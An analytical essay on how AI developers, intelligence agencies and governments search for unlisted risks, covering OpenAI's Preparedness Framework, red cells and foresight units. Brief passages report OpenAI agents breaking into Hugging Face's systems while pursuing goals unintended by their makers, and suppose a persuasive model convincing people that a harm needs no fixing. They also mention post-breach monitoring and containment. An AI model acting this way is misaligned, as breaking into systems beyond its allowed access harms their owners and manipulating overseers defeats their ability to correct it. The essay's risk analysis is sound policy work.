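Critics of OpenAI disagreed about this, and the disagreement is more useful than the usual complaint that a company has weakened its promises.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on the forum LessWrong and in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal of unknown unknowns because that part "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it", though he also called the company very untrustworthy on safety. In 2023 OpenAI had promised that independent outsiders would audit its evaluations, a commitment he thinks it also ignored. The new text leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, which he calls weaker but more honest.

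His claim that the idea never made sense is persuasive about the scorecard but much less so about the workstream. A score of "Low" for unknown risks can only mean that nobody has found any, which would also be true if nobody had looked. The score could even do harm by making the absence of a search look like a good result. But it makes sense to ask a few people to look for unlisted dangers and write a monthly report, and drug regulators do something similar. OpenAI could have removed unknown risks from the scorecard and still kept people looking for them.

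The second part, that OpenAI ignored the commitment, is a reason to correct the text, because a false promise misleads regulators and employees. Stein-Perlman's post gives no evidence for this claim, and the Challenge shows that OpenAI did something. But no later output is known, which fits his description better than it fits a process that OpenAI promised to run "continually". A company that finds it has not kept a promise can also start keeping it instead of removing it. Once the promise is removed, employees who think the search is too weak can no longer cite it.

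In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view. He objects that OpenAI now plans to deal with unknown unknowns by waiting to "revise the framework once they become known", whereas the old framework treated them as a threat even before they were identified. He argues that the new approach assumes people can list the ways things might go wrong and match each with a safeguard. He accepts that this can work for models that do only what their makers can anticipate, but expects it to fail against a system smarter than the people writing the list, because it could find a way none of them had thought of.

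He also criticizes the criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traces to Meta's framework. He accepts that society can cope with some harms after they start, but he argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing needed fixing, so a harm that seemed reversible might not be reversible in practice.

The two writers disagree mainly about whether a company can do anything about a danger it can't name. Without a theory of what will go wrong, it can still release a model to a few users first, keep a margin below each threshold, and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly. But a company could take all these general precautions without scoring unknown risks on a chart. Mowshowitz is right that a list can't be the only defence, but he doesn't show that the old scorecard row provided another one, because OpenAI never said what would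 have raised the score.

### What OpenAI has done since

The team that was supposed to run the search also changed. OpenAI reassigned Madry from his post as head of Preparedness in July 2024. By the spring of 2025, according to a company spokesperson, several teams shared the preparedness work, including groups working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Spreading the work may have made the listed tests better, but no single team was clearly responsible for unlisted risks any longer.

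In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company presents it as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but its definition of those risks covers only "foreseeable and material" ones. The word "foreseeable" makes legal sense, because it is unfair to punish a company for what nobody could have expected. But it is an awkward starting point for a scanning team, whose job is to find risks that people don't yet foresee.

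The document lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Harmful manipulation covers much of what OpenAI had dropped a year earlier under the name of persuasion. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring for it after release to testing models beforehand. The four risks match the compulsory list in the European Code of Practice, which suggests that the subject returned more because of the law than because of any internal search.

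OpenAI also describes an incident plan that could serve a scanning unit well. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators or the press, and response teams look for the root cause. But the first step is to decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident. A single complaint from someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot probably doesn't qualify, so someone would have to read thousands of such complaints together to notice that they might amount to a new risk.

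In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. This monitoring watches for bad behaviour by models and does not search for unlisted harms, although its logs would be a rich source for such a search. The added monitoring does show that OpenAI can find a large amount of computing power for safety when the danger is recent and embarrassing.

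OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November 2026. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges the work by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, protecting against misuse and misbehaviour after release, and responding to incidents. Until the rewritten framework appears, it is unclear whether OpenAI will restore a search for risks outside the list.

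### The 20 per cent pledge

The earlier promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this work. Compute is computing power, chiefly specialised chips. The team worked on alignment, the problem of making a model do what its designers intend, so its history is not evidence of whether a search for new risks would find any. It is relevant because a company publicly reserved a share of its scarcest resource for long-term safety work.

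"Secured to date" ties the share to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the reserve would not grow as the company bought more chips. "Over the next four years" is ambiguous. It could mean a fifth of that stock every year, a fifth in total spread evenly at about 5 per cent a year, or a fifth in total with very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

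OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after about ten months, when its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about six people, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In 2026 the *New Yorker* put the share at 1 to 2 per cent.

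These accounts agree with one another, and Leike gave his under his own name. But they come largely from people who were close to a bitter dispute, and outsiders can't check them without OpenAI's records of who used its computers. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the promise is read. If it meant 20 per cent a year, the reported share was between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. If it meant an even 5 per cent a year, the reported share was between a fifth and two-fifths, assuming the *New Yorker*'s percentage refers to the same stock of chips. On any reading, the team ended before the reserve could have reached its full size.

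A later, smaller case involved staff rather than computing power. By February 2026, OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team, a small group concerned with the company's purpose and its effects on society. It also had a chief futurist, a title that sounds close to horizon scanning, but in July 2026 the holder was reported to be leaving. One person can read widely and warn colleagues, but can't run thousands of trials on a suspected failure, and the work is likely to stop when that person leaves. Neither change proves that anyone wanted to end the search for new risks, because companies often reorganise and small groups with no product or deadline are easy to change.

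### What the other developers have written down

OpenAI's 2023 text was unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by a team at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, against 65 criteria adapted from the process of Campos and colleagues. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on identifying unknown risks.

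A framework scores 0 if it does not mention a subject, 10 if it mentions the subject in passing with almost no detail, and 25 if it covers the subject partially with limited information. The higher scores are 50, 75, 90 and 100. Amazon and the Emirati company G42, for example, make only a passing reference when they indicate that red teaming may turn up new risks, as does NVIDIA when it says it may test for "emerging risks". The scorers found no company that explicitly stated an intention to discover new categories of risk or new routes to harm. One researcher scored the frameworks first on this part, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

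OpenAI scored highest on risk identification overall, at 32 per cent, mainly because it describes known dangers in detail. The assessment came after the 2025 revision. The 2023 text promised a continual process and a named team. It would probably have scored better on unknown risks, perhaps 25 per cent, though the criterion centres on open-ended red teaming, which OpenAI had not described.

These scores measure written commitments. Developers may search for new risks without having promised to, or fail to do what they promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI team gave Anthropic no credit for the open-ended red teaming described in research the company published in 2022, because they couldn't tell whether it was a continuing practice or an experiment that had ended. By contrast, xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying document on test results, although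 it had committed to sharing them.

Companies also have a reason to write down less than they do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A developer can easily keep a promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, and can easily prove that it did. Both are harder with a promise to search continually for unknown risks, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making one. If companies are leaving out such promises for this reason, the scores will understate what they do, and stricter enforcement could lead them to write even less about exploration in their frameworks.

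Several of the frameworks also make it hard to add new risks to their lists. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out risks from models that act or copy themselves autonomously because it considers studies of them methodologically immature. Almost any emerging risk would fail that test, since the evidence for emerging risks is immature by definition. Meta starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal paths that could lead to each. This is among the best work in the frameworks on how harm might occur, and the SaferAI team rated it the highest of the 12, at 41 per cent. Meta can use this method to find new routes to a listed catastrophe, but the method includes no way to add a catastrophe to the list.

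Some developers have since revised their frameworks. The SaferAI scores for Anthropic are based on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so they don't describe its current commitments. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments would include "systematic risk identification", and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The new levels measure dangers within existing domains more finely, which should help testers, but they don't cover dangers that don't yet have a domain.

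## What do intelligence red cells and devil's advocate units show?

OpenAI's written promise to search for unlisted risks lasted less than two years. Intelligence agencies have tried since the 1970s to maintain teams for similar work, usually after a surprise attack in which most of their analysts had shared the same mistaken belief. These teams argue against the accepted view, a practice called alternative analysis. Five cases have enough of a public record to compare.

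| Case | Origin | Size | Answered to | Who chose the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colby's devil's advocate, 1973–75 | Surprise attack on Israel, October 1973 | Never settled: one person, a small panel or a full office | Head of US intelligence (as proposed) | Senior officials, paper by paper (as proposed) |
| Team B, 1976 | Hardliners' distrust of CIA estimates | Three panels of outsiders | CIA director | Mainly the president's advisory board |
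| CIA Red Cell, from 2001 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 6 to 10 at first, later 12 or 13 | CIA director (at its founding) | The unit |
| US aviation regulator's red team, from 1995 | Need to test airport security | 6 or 7 | The regulator | Fixed by its task |
| Israeli devil's advocate department | The same 1973 attack | Reportedly one officer by 2023 | Head of military intelligence | Apparently its head |

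### Colby's proposal, and why nobody decided on it

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In a bulletin of the same date, the CIA judged that neither side seemed bent on starting a war, and two days earlier the American agencies had jointly reported that major hostilities were unlikely. The agencies knew troops were massing on the borders, but they thought the Syrian build-up was defensive and the Egyptian one was an exercise. William Colby had been director of central intelligence, overseeing the CIA and the other agencies, for about a month. He told Henry Kissinger that analysts needed an "automatic challenge" to their consensus.

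"Everyone wants a challenge mechanism," one of Colby's staff wrote that November, predicting a quarrel over the details. The staff ran some trials, including one in January 1974 in which a staff member played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. They then interviewed current and former managers of intelligence production, and in November 1974 they set out the options. These ranged from a temporary challenger for a single paper to a new office the size of the existing group of national intelligence officers, who oversaw the main joint estimates.

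Most of the managers disliked the idea, and some of their reasons were good. They thought dissent was most useful early, among the analysts drafting a paper. Someone whose job is to disagree may drift towards extreme positions, partly because everybody knows the disagreement is an act. One officer asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that the agencies had no grounds to believe. George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

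Richard Shryock, whose division had written the proposal, had a better account of the challenger's purpose. He thought the challenge should help the analysts and need not reach the policymaker. It should remind experts that they might have overlooked something, or suppressed it without noticing. Shryock therefore wanted a challenger who did not share the experts' preconceptions and did not read all of the day's intelligence. In an AI company, that would be an argument against staffing a scanning unit with people on loan from release testing.

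The staff also observed that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have a real effect. The same observation applies to most of the AI proposals described earlier. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise under which a senior official would appoint a devil's advocate for a particular paper, normally only if the paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great damage if wrong. No decision by Colby has come to light, and the initiative lapsed. Nobody had opposed its aim, but sixteen months had passed since the war, the people consulted were largely those whose work would be challenged, and they could point to existing procedures that might do the job.

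Even if Colby had signed it, the compromise would not have created a search for dangers that nobody had listed, because the devil's advocate would have critiqued a particular paper. The equivalent in an AI company would be a person who challenges the cyber team's conclusions before each release.

### Team B: a challenge with a sponsor

In 1976 a challenge did go ahead, because people outside the agencies demanded it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a rival assessment of Soviet strategic weapons in August 1975, but Colby put it off. The board asked again the following spring, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, said at the book's launch that hardliners in the Ford administration did not believe the CIA's conclusion that the United States was ahead in missiles and nuclear warheads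 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Red Team*, transcript).

The CIA's analysts became Team A. Bush and a committee of the advisory board picked outside experts for three rival panels, all known as Team B. Two of these studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and they worked with the analysts constructively and without publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied the much broader question of what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. It reached a far more alarming conclusion than Team A and presented it in a long polemic against the agency's analysts. Somebody soon leaked the document, which angered Bush and gave opponents of détente a new text to cite.

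After the Cold War, many historians concluded that the Pipes panel, known as Team B, had exaggerated Soviet power. That alone would not discredit the exercise, since a challenger will often be wrong. The more serious fault was that a board unhappy with the existing answer helped to choose both the question and the people who would answer it. In 2005, a commission reviewing American intelligence on Iraq's weapons still wanted contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but criticised Team B for only taking a harder line.

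An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. Managers who think a release threshold is too strict could invite outsiders known to share their view to challenge the test results. Safety staff convinced of a particular danger could likewise invite people who agree with them, and call the result a search for new risks. The two quiet panels suggest that asking narrow technical questions is a partial defence, since it leaves less room for a sponsor's politics. But a scanning unit can't confine itself to narrow questions, so it matters more who appoints its members and whether one faction can appoint them all.

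### The CIA Red Cell

Before September 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorism Center had done very little alternative analysis. According to an article reposted on the blog Isegoria, the agency's inspector general later found one example from the centre's analytic group, whose analysts said they "did not have the luxury to do so". This is closer to direct evidence that urgent work crowds out the search for surprises than anything in IRGC's interviews. However, the analysts were speaking from memory, had just been through a disaster and had reason to mention how busy they were.

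Two days after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet ordered a new unit, which he named the Red Cell because it sounded conspiratorial. According to a summary of Zenko's *Red Team*, the unit's brief was to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Zenko has said once that it had six or seven founders and another time that it had about ten. None was an expert on terrorism, as Tenet intended. His reasoning was close to Shryock's, that people who know a subject in detail are the least likely to notice when it is about to change.

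Zenko described how the unit works in a call with students, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*. It had grown to 12 or 13 people from across the intelligence agencies, who stayed for about two years on average and then returned to their old jobs. They chose their own topics and skipped the coordination process, in which other offices read a draft and ask for changes that tend to bring it back to the agreed view. Their papers carried a distinct marking so that readers would not mistake them for the agency's official judgement.

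This arrangement protects the choice of topics, which is the hardest resource to protect, and costs about a dozen salaries. Freedom from coordination matters as much, because a scanning unit in an AI company might be free to study anything and still have to clear its report with the product team it criticises.

A declassified Red Cell report dated 13 March 2003 is numbered 107. If the numbering started at one and included every report, the unit produced about six a month in its first year and a half. Its early memos were about three pages long, with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave". The unit first wrote about terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. One memo from 2010 was about keeping up West European support for the war in Afghanistan, and another was about what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

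Zenko interviewed CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries, and reported that they all loved the Red Cell because it made them think differently. Philip Mudd, then a senior manager in the Counterterrorism Center, was less sure. According to the article on Isegoria, he had no objection to the memos but would always ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The two reactions are compatible, because a cabinet secretary can enjoy a surprising memo without having to act on it, while a manager who would have to move staff in response wants to know which staff to move and where.

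Richard Haass, who worked at the State Department when the unit began, suggested at Zenko's book launch that the name "Red Cell" might be a weakness, because readers could dismiss anything from a red cell as the work of gadflies. Zenko accepted that the Red Cell had become an institution and that people grew used to being provoked. The CIA has tried to keep readers' attention by timing the unit's papers to the president's schedule. This makes the papers more useful but also draws the unit towards subjects already on the White House calendar.

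Most of the Red Cell's work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it was right or whether it changed many decisions. Its budget is not public either. Zenko lists its analyses before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as successful red teaming, but in that case the unit was helping with a question its leaders had already asked. Most awkwardly, the Red Cell already existed when the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Two of its declassified papers from March 2003, just before the invasion, discuss what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. It would be more useful to know whether anyone in the unit argued that the weapons did not exist and, if so, who read the argument.

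The Red Cell was still operating 20 years after it began, long after Tenet had left. This supports protecting such units, since a small unit with its own topics and a director's backing continued after the emergency that led to its creation. It is much weaker evidence that such a unit finds what others miss.

### The airport testers

The team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could demonstrate weaknesses instead of arguing that they existed. From 1995 its six or seven security experts tried to get weapons and explosives past airport screeners, and they consistently succeeded. They reported each weakness to the FAA, but Zenko found that the agency's leaders ignored the results and did little to make the airlines improve.

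These findings were about as clear as a red team can produce, because the tester had walked through with the weapon and nobody had to weigh a theory about an enemy's intentions. But clear evidence doesn't help much when the person who receives it would rather avoid a fight. Here, the regulator would have had to force the airlines, which were responsible for screening at the time, to pay for better checks.

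Zenko found the same pattern among companies that hire hackers to test their computer networks. The testers get in almost every time, often through the same weak passwords as before, and some executives set the report aside. Airport results also stayed poor. Around 2015, Department of Homeland Security staff got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

The FAA might not have prevented the attacks of 11 September even if it had listened to its red team. The hijackers are thought to have carried short-bladed knives, some of which passengers could legally take on board, while the red team had been testing whether forbidden objects got through. A scanning unit would have been better suited to ask whether the list of forbidden objects was still right for hijackers who were willing to die.

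### The Israeli department and its four warnings

Israel, which was surprised by the same war that prompted Colby's proposal, did create a permanent unit. A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat found that Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had clung to a mistaken belief that Egypt would not attack. The reforms that followed gave Aman a devil's advocate department nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

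By 2023 the department reportedly had a staff of one. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) cites a television interview in which a senior Aman officer said that it was the only department that small. She said it lacked the means for the kind of deep research done by Aman's main analysis department, and she called official statements about it lip service. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, also found that the function had been "greatly diminished".

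The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit disputed the prevailing view shortly before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report about a letter he wrote that December. In it, he said he had sent notes on 21 and 26 September to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He said he had also argued his case in person at the annual strategic assessment of Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, on 26 September, and at a weekly debate before its head, Aharon Haliva, the next day.

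The officer made a strategic argument that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. Nearly everyone senior believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. Wagner adds that the warning mentioned likely shootings and kidnappings, but nothing on the scale of what happened. The officer gave no date or place and did not predict a mass assault across the border.

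A member of Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, had much more of that detail. According to Israel National News, the Hamas rehearsals she recorded included taking over Israeli towns, shooting down aircraft and attacking public buildings. The exercises matched a Hamas attack plan that Israel already held. Hanauer and Connell quote a lieutenant colonel's reply, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers who watched the border through cameras had also reported unusual drills for months.

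The devil's advocate could explain why Hamas might attack and the analyst in Unit 8200 could describe how, so their accounts would have been far harder to dismiss together. Wagner could not establish whether the devil's advocate ever saw the analyst's material or the border soldiers' reports. A one-person unit with no research staff was badly placed to find them.

These accounts need some caution because the officer described his own foresight after the event, and his letter became public through a leak. Wagner thinks the leaked material is probably genuine but that somebody selected it to keep attention on the army's failures and away from the politicians'. It would also help to know how often the department had issued similar warnings in earlier years when nothing happened. A devil's advocate has to disagree whether or not there is good reason to, so a reader can't learn much from the disagreement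 alone.

### Did nobody look, was nobody told, or did nobody act?

Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and the Israeli case contains some of each.

The border soldiers, the analyst in Unit 8200 and the devil's advocate all noticed warning signs. But Hanauer and Connell found that leaders ranked Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank as greater threats and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Aman's officers also dismissed the captured plan as aspirational, so no one told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was carrying it out. A protected search would have been most useful at that point, because it could have kept a few people working on a question that everyone else had been told was less important.

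The devil's advocate's warning was vague but reached the top, and his notes circulated widely, by his account and Wagner's. The more detailed warnings mostly seem to have stopped lower down, though this is disputed. Ynetnews' *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that Haliva and two other intelligence chiefs deny having received the Unit 8200 document, while a soldier says he mentioned its author's concern to Haliva three days before the attack. Israel National News describes another report that went no higher than the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who classed it as a "show of force".

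The devil's advocate's four warnings had no visible effect, and for them the best explanation is that nobody acted. Early on 7 October, after signs of unusual activity in Gaza, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, received a summary of the intelligence officials' views. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that they were said to be unanimous that Hamas was in its routine mode. Eleven days earlier the devil's advocate had disputed that view in writing, but his dissent had evidently left no mark on the summary. (Halevi himself sat down and wrote a note that he should not think this was nothing.)

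Calling up reserves every time a devil's advocate expects trouble would be ruinous, but the army could have responded to the warning of a confrontation "soon" with smaller steps. Three battalions had moved from the Gaza border to the West Bank in the weeks before the attack, and the warning was a reason to reconsider that move, or at least to ask Unit 8200 what it had seen lately. Jones and Pinfold argue in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that the agencies deferred to mistaken assumptions and short-sighted priorities set by the prime minister's office. If so, a stronger devil's advocate inside the army might have changed little, because it would have been arguing with people who did not set those priorities.

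Israel's experience fits both predictions set out at the start. The unit shrank, as supporters of protected budgets would expect, and its findings went unused, as critics would expect. More staff might have given the unit the evidence for a sharper warning, but its findings would still have gone unused.

### What carries over to AI

All these units dealt with dangers that came from people with aims, so an analyst could reason from the aims to the methods. The Red Cell could ask what bin Laden might try next, and the airport testers could play the smuggler. Many AI risks have no such person behind them. Nobody plans for users to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for example, so a team would miss that harm if it spent its time imagining enemies instead of studying users.

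Playing the opponent still makes sense for deliberate misuse. It may also be useful for AI agents that pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A red cell can ask what such an agent would gain by breaking out and how it would do it. But these are the dangers developers are most likely to have listed already.

Questioning one's own side applies better to AI risk than imitating an enemy does, though Zenko considers it harder. Several assumptions in AI safety frameworks deserve this questioning. OpenAI, for example, based its Preparedness Challenge on the assumption that catastrophic harm begins with a malicious user. A few people with the Red Cell's freedom could spend a month arguing that it can begin without one.

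An AI unit that can reproduce a suspected failure has an advantage the intelligence units lacked. The Israeli officer couldn't run Hamas's decision a thousand times to see how often it ended in war. If a scanning unit can report how often a model encourages delusions, a manager can retrain or delay the model, which answers Mudd's question. The advantage shrinks for harms that build up over years or arise between people, where the unit would have to argue from motives, trends and scattered reports, as the intelligence units did. The FAA's experience is also a reason not to expect too much from proof.

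The Red Cell's two-year tours would suit an AI company, where few good researchers want to leave model work permanently. The tours bring in people who have not yet absorbed the unit's habits and send people back who know how to raise an odd finding. However, a researcher who expects to rejoin the cyber team soon may hesitate to embarrass it. At least one or two members should stay longer, because the unit also needs somebody who can recognize slow harms by remembering what the complaints looked like three years ago.

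As far as is known, none of the units could require anyone to reply. Wagner proposes that analysts who discount a warning should have to justify this by stating which competing explanations they have ruled out, what would follow if they were wrong, and when they will review their assumptions. A developer could ask the same of whoever receives a scanning unit's finding. Some managers would reply with boilerplate, but even a poor answer would record who had read the warning and what they believed at the time, and the unit could return to it when more complaints arrived.

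## What do government foresight units show?

Government foresight units collect hints of change and decide which ones deserve attention. They resemble the scanning team an AI company would need more closely than red cells do, because a red cell argues against a view that is already accepted. Britain, Singapore and the United States have all run foresight units for many years, and the histories of these units show who closes them and why. The best evidence on whether scanning finds anything comes from outside government, from a yearly scan in wildlife conservation whose organisers have checked their early results.

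### How a scan works

Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* that a systematic scan begins with deciding its purpose and choosing possible signals and sources, before any collecting or sorting. The purpose constrains every later step. They observe that scans often concentrate on known risks, which somebody is usually monitoring already, though a sponsor may also ask for "wild cards", or unlikely events with large effects.

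The annual conservation horizon scan began after the field missed a problem. In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall thinking that their field could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, organised the first global scan in 2009, and its panel has repeated it every year since.

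Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues (2026), in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, give the numbers for the latest one. It followed roughly these steps:

1. A panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers asked their contacts for ideas and drew up a list of 96 issues.
2. Each member scored every issue privately. An issue scores high if few people know about it and it is likely to matter a great deal.
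3. The panel kept the 35 highest-ranked issues, and members looked into the evidence for issues that other people had proposed.
4. The panel discussed the 35 at a workshop and scored them again.
5. The 15 highest-ranked issues went into a paper in a scientific journal.

One of the 15 was the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on land use. If enough people eat less, farmers may grow different crops or need fewer fields, which could help or harm wildlife. Ecologists watching wildlife and drug regulators studying patients would each miss this link, which is a good reason to hold meetings of people from different fields.

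How a panel combines its scores affects which issues it picks. The organisers now rank issues by the median score instead of the mean, to reduce bias. Suppose five people score an odd issue 900, 850, 300, 250 and 200, and a more familiar one 450, 420, 400, 390 and 340. The odd issue has the higher mean (500 against 400), but the familiar one has the higher median (400 against 300). Using the median stops two enthusiasts from pushing a pet subject onto the list, but it also excludes an issue that only two people understand, which may be the one the scan exists to find. An AI unit could use the median for its main list and let each member save one issue a year regardless of its score.

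Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific issues work best, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague issues are hard to respond to, and most people have already heard of them. By this standard, "some users of companion apps describe withdrawal symptoms during outages" is a better entry than "AI may damage relationships". The organisers also say they have struggled to recruit people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. An AI company would have plenty of technologists but few people who know what goes on in schools or clinics.

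Software can help collect signals, though Miles and colleagues include a discouraging example. In April 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot what types of weak signal could give early warning of disease outbreaks. It listed fever cases in emergency departments, mosquito activity, bird die-offs and other things that health agencies already watch. They then asked a different question, what might predict a disease's spread beyond the first outbreak, and got practically the same answer. Models have improved greatly since then, so this isn't evidence about current ones, but a scanning unit could run the same simple check on any tool it plans to use.

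### Britain and Singapore

The British government opened a Horizon Scanning Centre in 2005, in the office that supports its chief scientific adviser. The centre commissioned more than 200 short papers on possible developments over the following 50 years. One of them considered whether robots might eventually demand legal rights. Journalists enjoyed it, and some robotics researchers complained that it was sensationalist. The paper looks better now that researchers seriously study the welfare of AI systems. Even so, a minister who read it in 2006 could have asked, as Philip Mudd did about the CIA Red Cell's memos, what exactly he was supposed to do with it.

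In a 2013 review for the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, Sir Jon Day, who chaired the committee that oversees British intelligence assessments, concluded that government departments did a good deal of horizon scanning, but did it separately, and that the results did not reliably reach senior decision-makers. The government responded by giving the work more senior backing, setting up a new programme in the Cabinet Office under a group of top officials led by the Cabinet Secretary.

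The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the new arrangements in 2014 and was not convinced they were an improvement. It criticised the programme for involving too few outsiders and making too little use of the Government Office for Science, which already had an experienced foresight team. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science then formed a joint team, and the central team is now in the Government Office for Science. Within about ten years, the work had moved to the centre of government and partway back. Nobody had decided to end the foresight work, but staff lost time and contacts with each move. A better test of whether departments used the results would have been to pick 30 of the centre's papers and ask each department what it had done about them.

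Advocates of placing foresight units near political leaders usually cite Singapore. Its defence ministry began scenario planning in the 1980s. In 2004, after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the discovery of terrorist plots, the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme within the national security secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. The programme's software and methods let analysts in different agencies compare their observations. The Centre for Strategic Futures, which opened in 2009, takes on broader questions and has been in the Prime Minister's Office since 2015.

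Both had unusually lasting support from Peter Ho, who headed the civil service until 2010 and then became the centre's senior adviser. Ho has popularised the term "black elephant" for a problem that everybody can see but nobody wants to deal with, and that people call an unforeseeable shock after it does damage. Horizon scanning cannot do much about such problems, because everybody already knows about them.

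Singapore's experience is weak evidence that a unit will last if it sits near the head of government, because the same party has governed since 1959 and no incoming government has had to decide whether to keep a unit its opponents set up. Closeness to power has also not removed blind spots. SARS was one of the reasons for the scanning programme, yet most of Singapore's recorded COVID-19 cases in 2020 were among migrant workers in crowded dormitories. Analysts may have missed the danger, or officials may have known of it and left the dormitories as they were.

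### Three American offices

The United States has had more changes of government, and its foresight offices have fared worse.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The office resembled an AI scanning unit more than most of the others did, because it started with a technology and looked for effects that people had overlooked. A board of 12 members of Congress, six from each party, governed it. By the end it had an annual budget of about $22 million and could employ up to 143 full-time staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it produced around 750 assessments, papers and other documents in just over two decades.

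Many members of Congress thought the Office of Technology Assessment's reports were balanced and authoritative, but others thought them slow, costly or biased. In the funding debate, critics mainly argued that the office duplicated work other bodies did or could do. Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections, and in 1995 Congress stopped funding the office as part of a wider effort to shrink government.

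Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment. More than 30 years after losing its funding, the office still exists in statute, with no staff and no money. The House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive it in 2019, but the final budget left this out. A legal mandate is therefore weaker protection than it looks if legislators can leave it unfunded. The European Food Safety Authority's duty to look for emerging risks may be safer, partly because the authority also does other work that is hard to do without, while the Office of Technology Assessment had no other job.

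The claim of duplication can be roughly checked. Congress later told the Government Accountability Office, its audit body, to do technology assessments. The auditors published 16 between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, while the old office had produced more than 30 documents a year. This comparison overstates the gap, because the old office's total includes background papers and workshop proceedings. Still, Congress had no substantial replacement for more than 20 years, until the auditors set up a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 analysts and plans to expand to 140.

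The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had a different kind of protection. It opened in 1973 to compare American military strength with that of rivals and look 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall ran it from that November until January 2015, under eight presidents. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defence of the office, puts its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million. The office sent its findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders, so other offices could not block or weaken them, much as the Red Cell skipped coordination.

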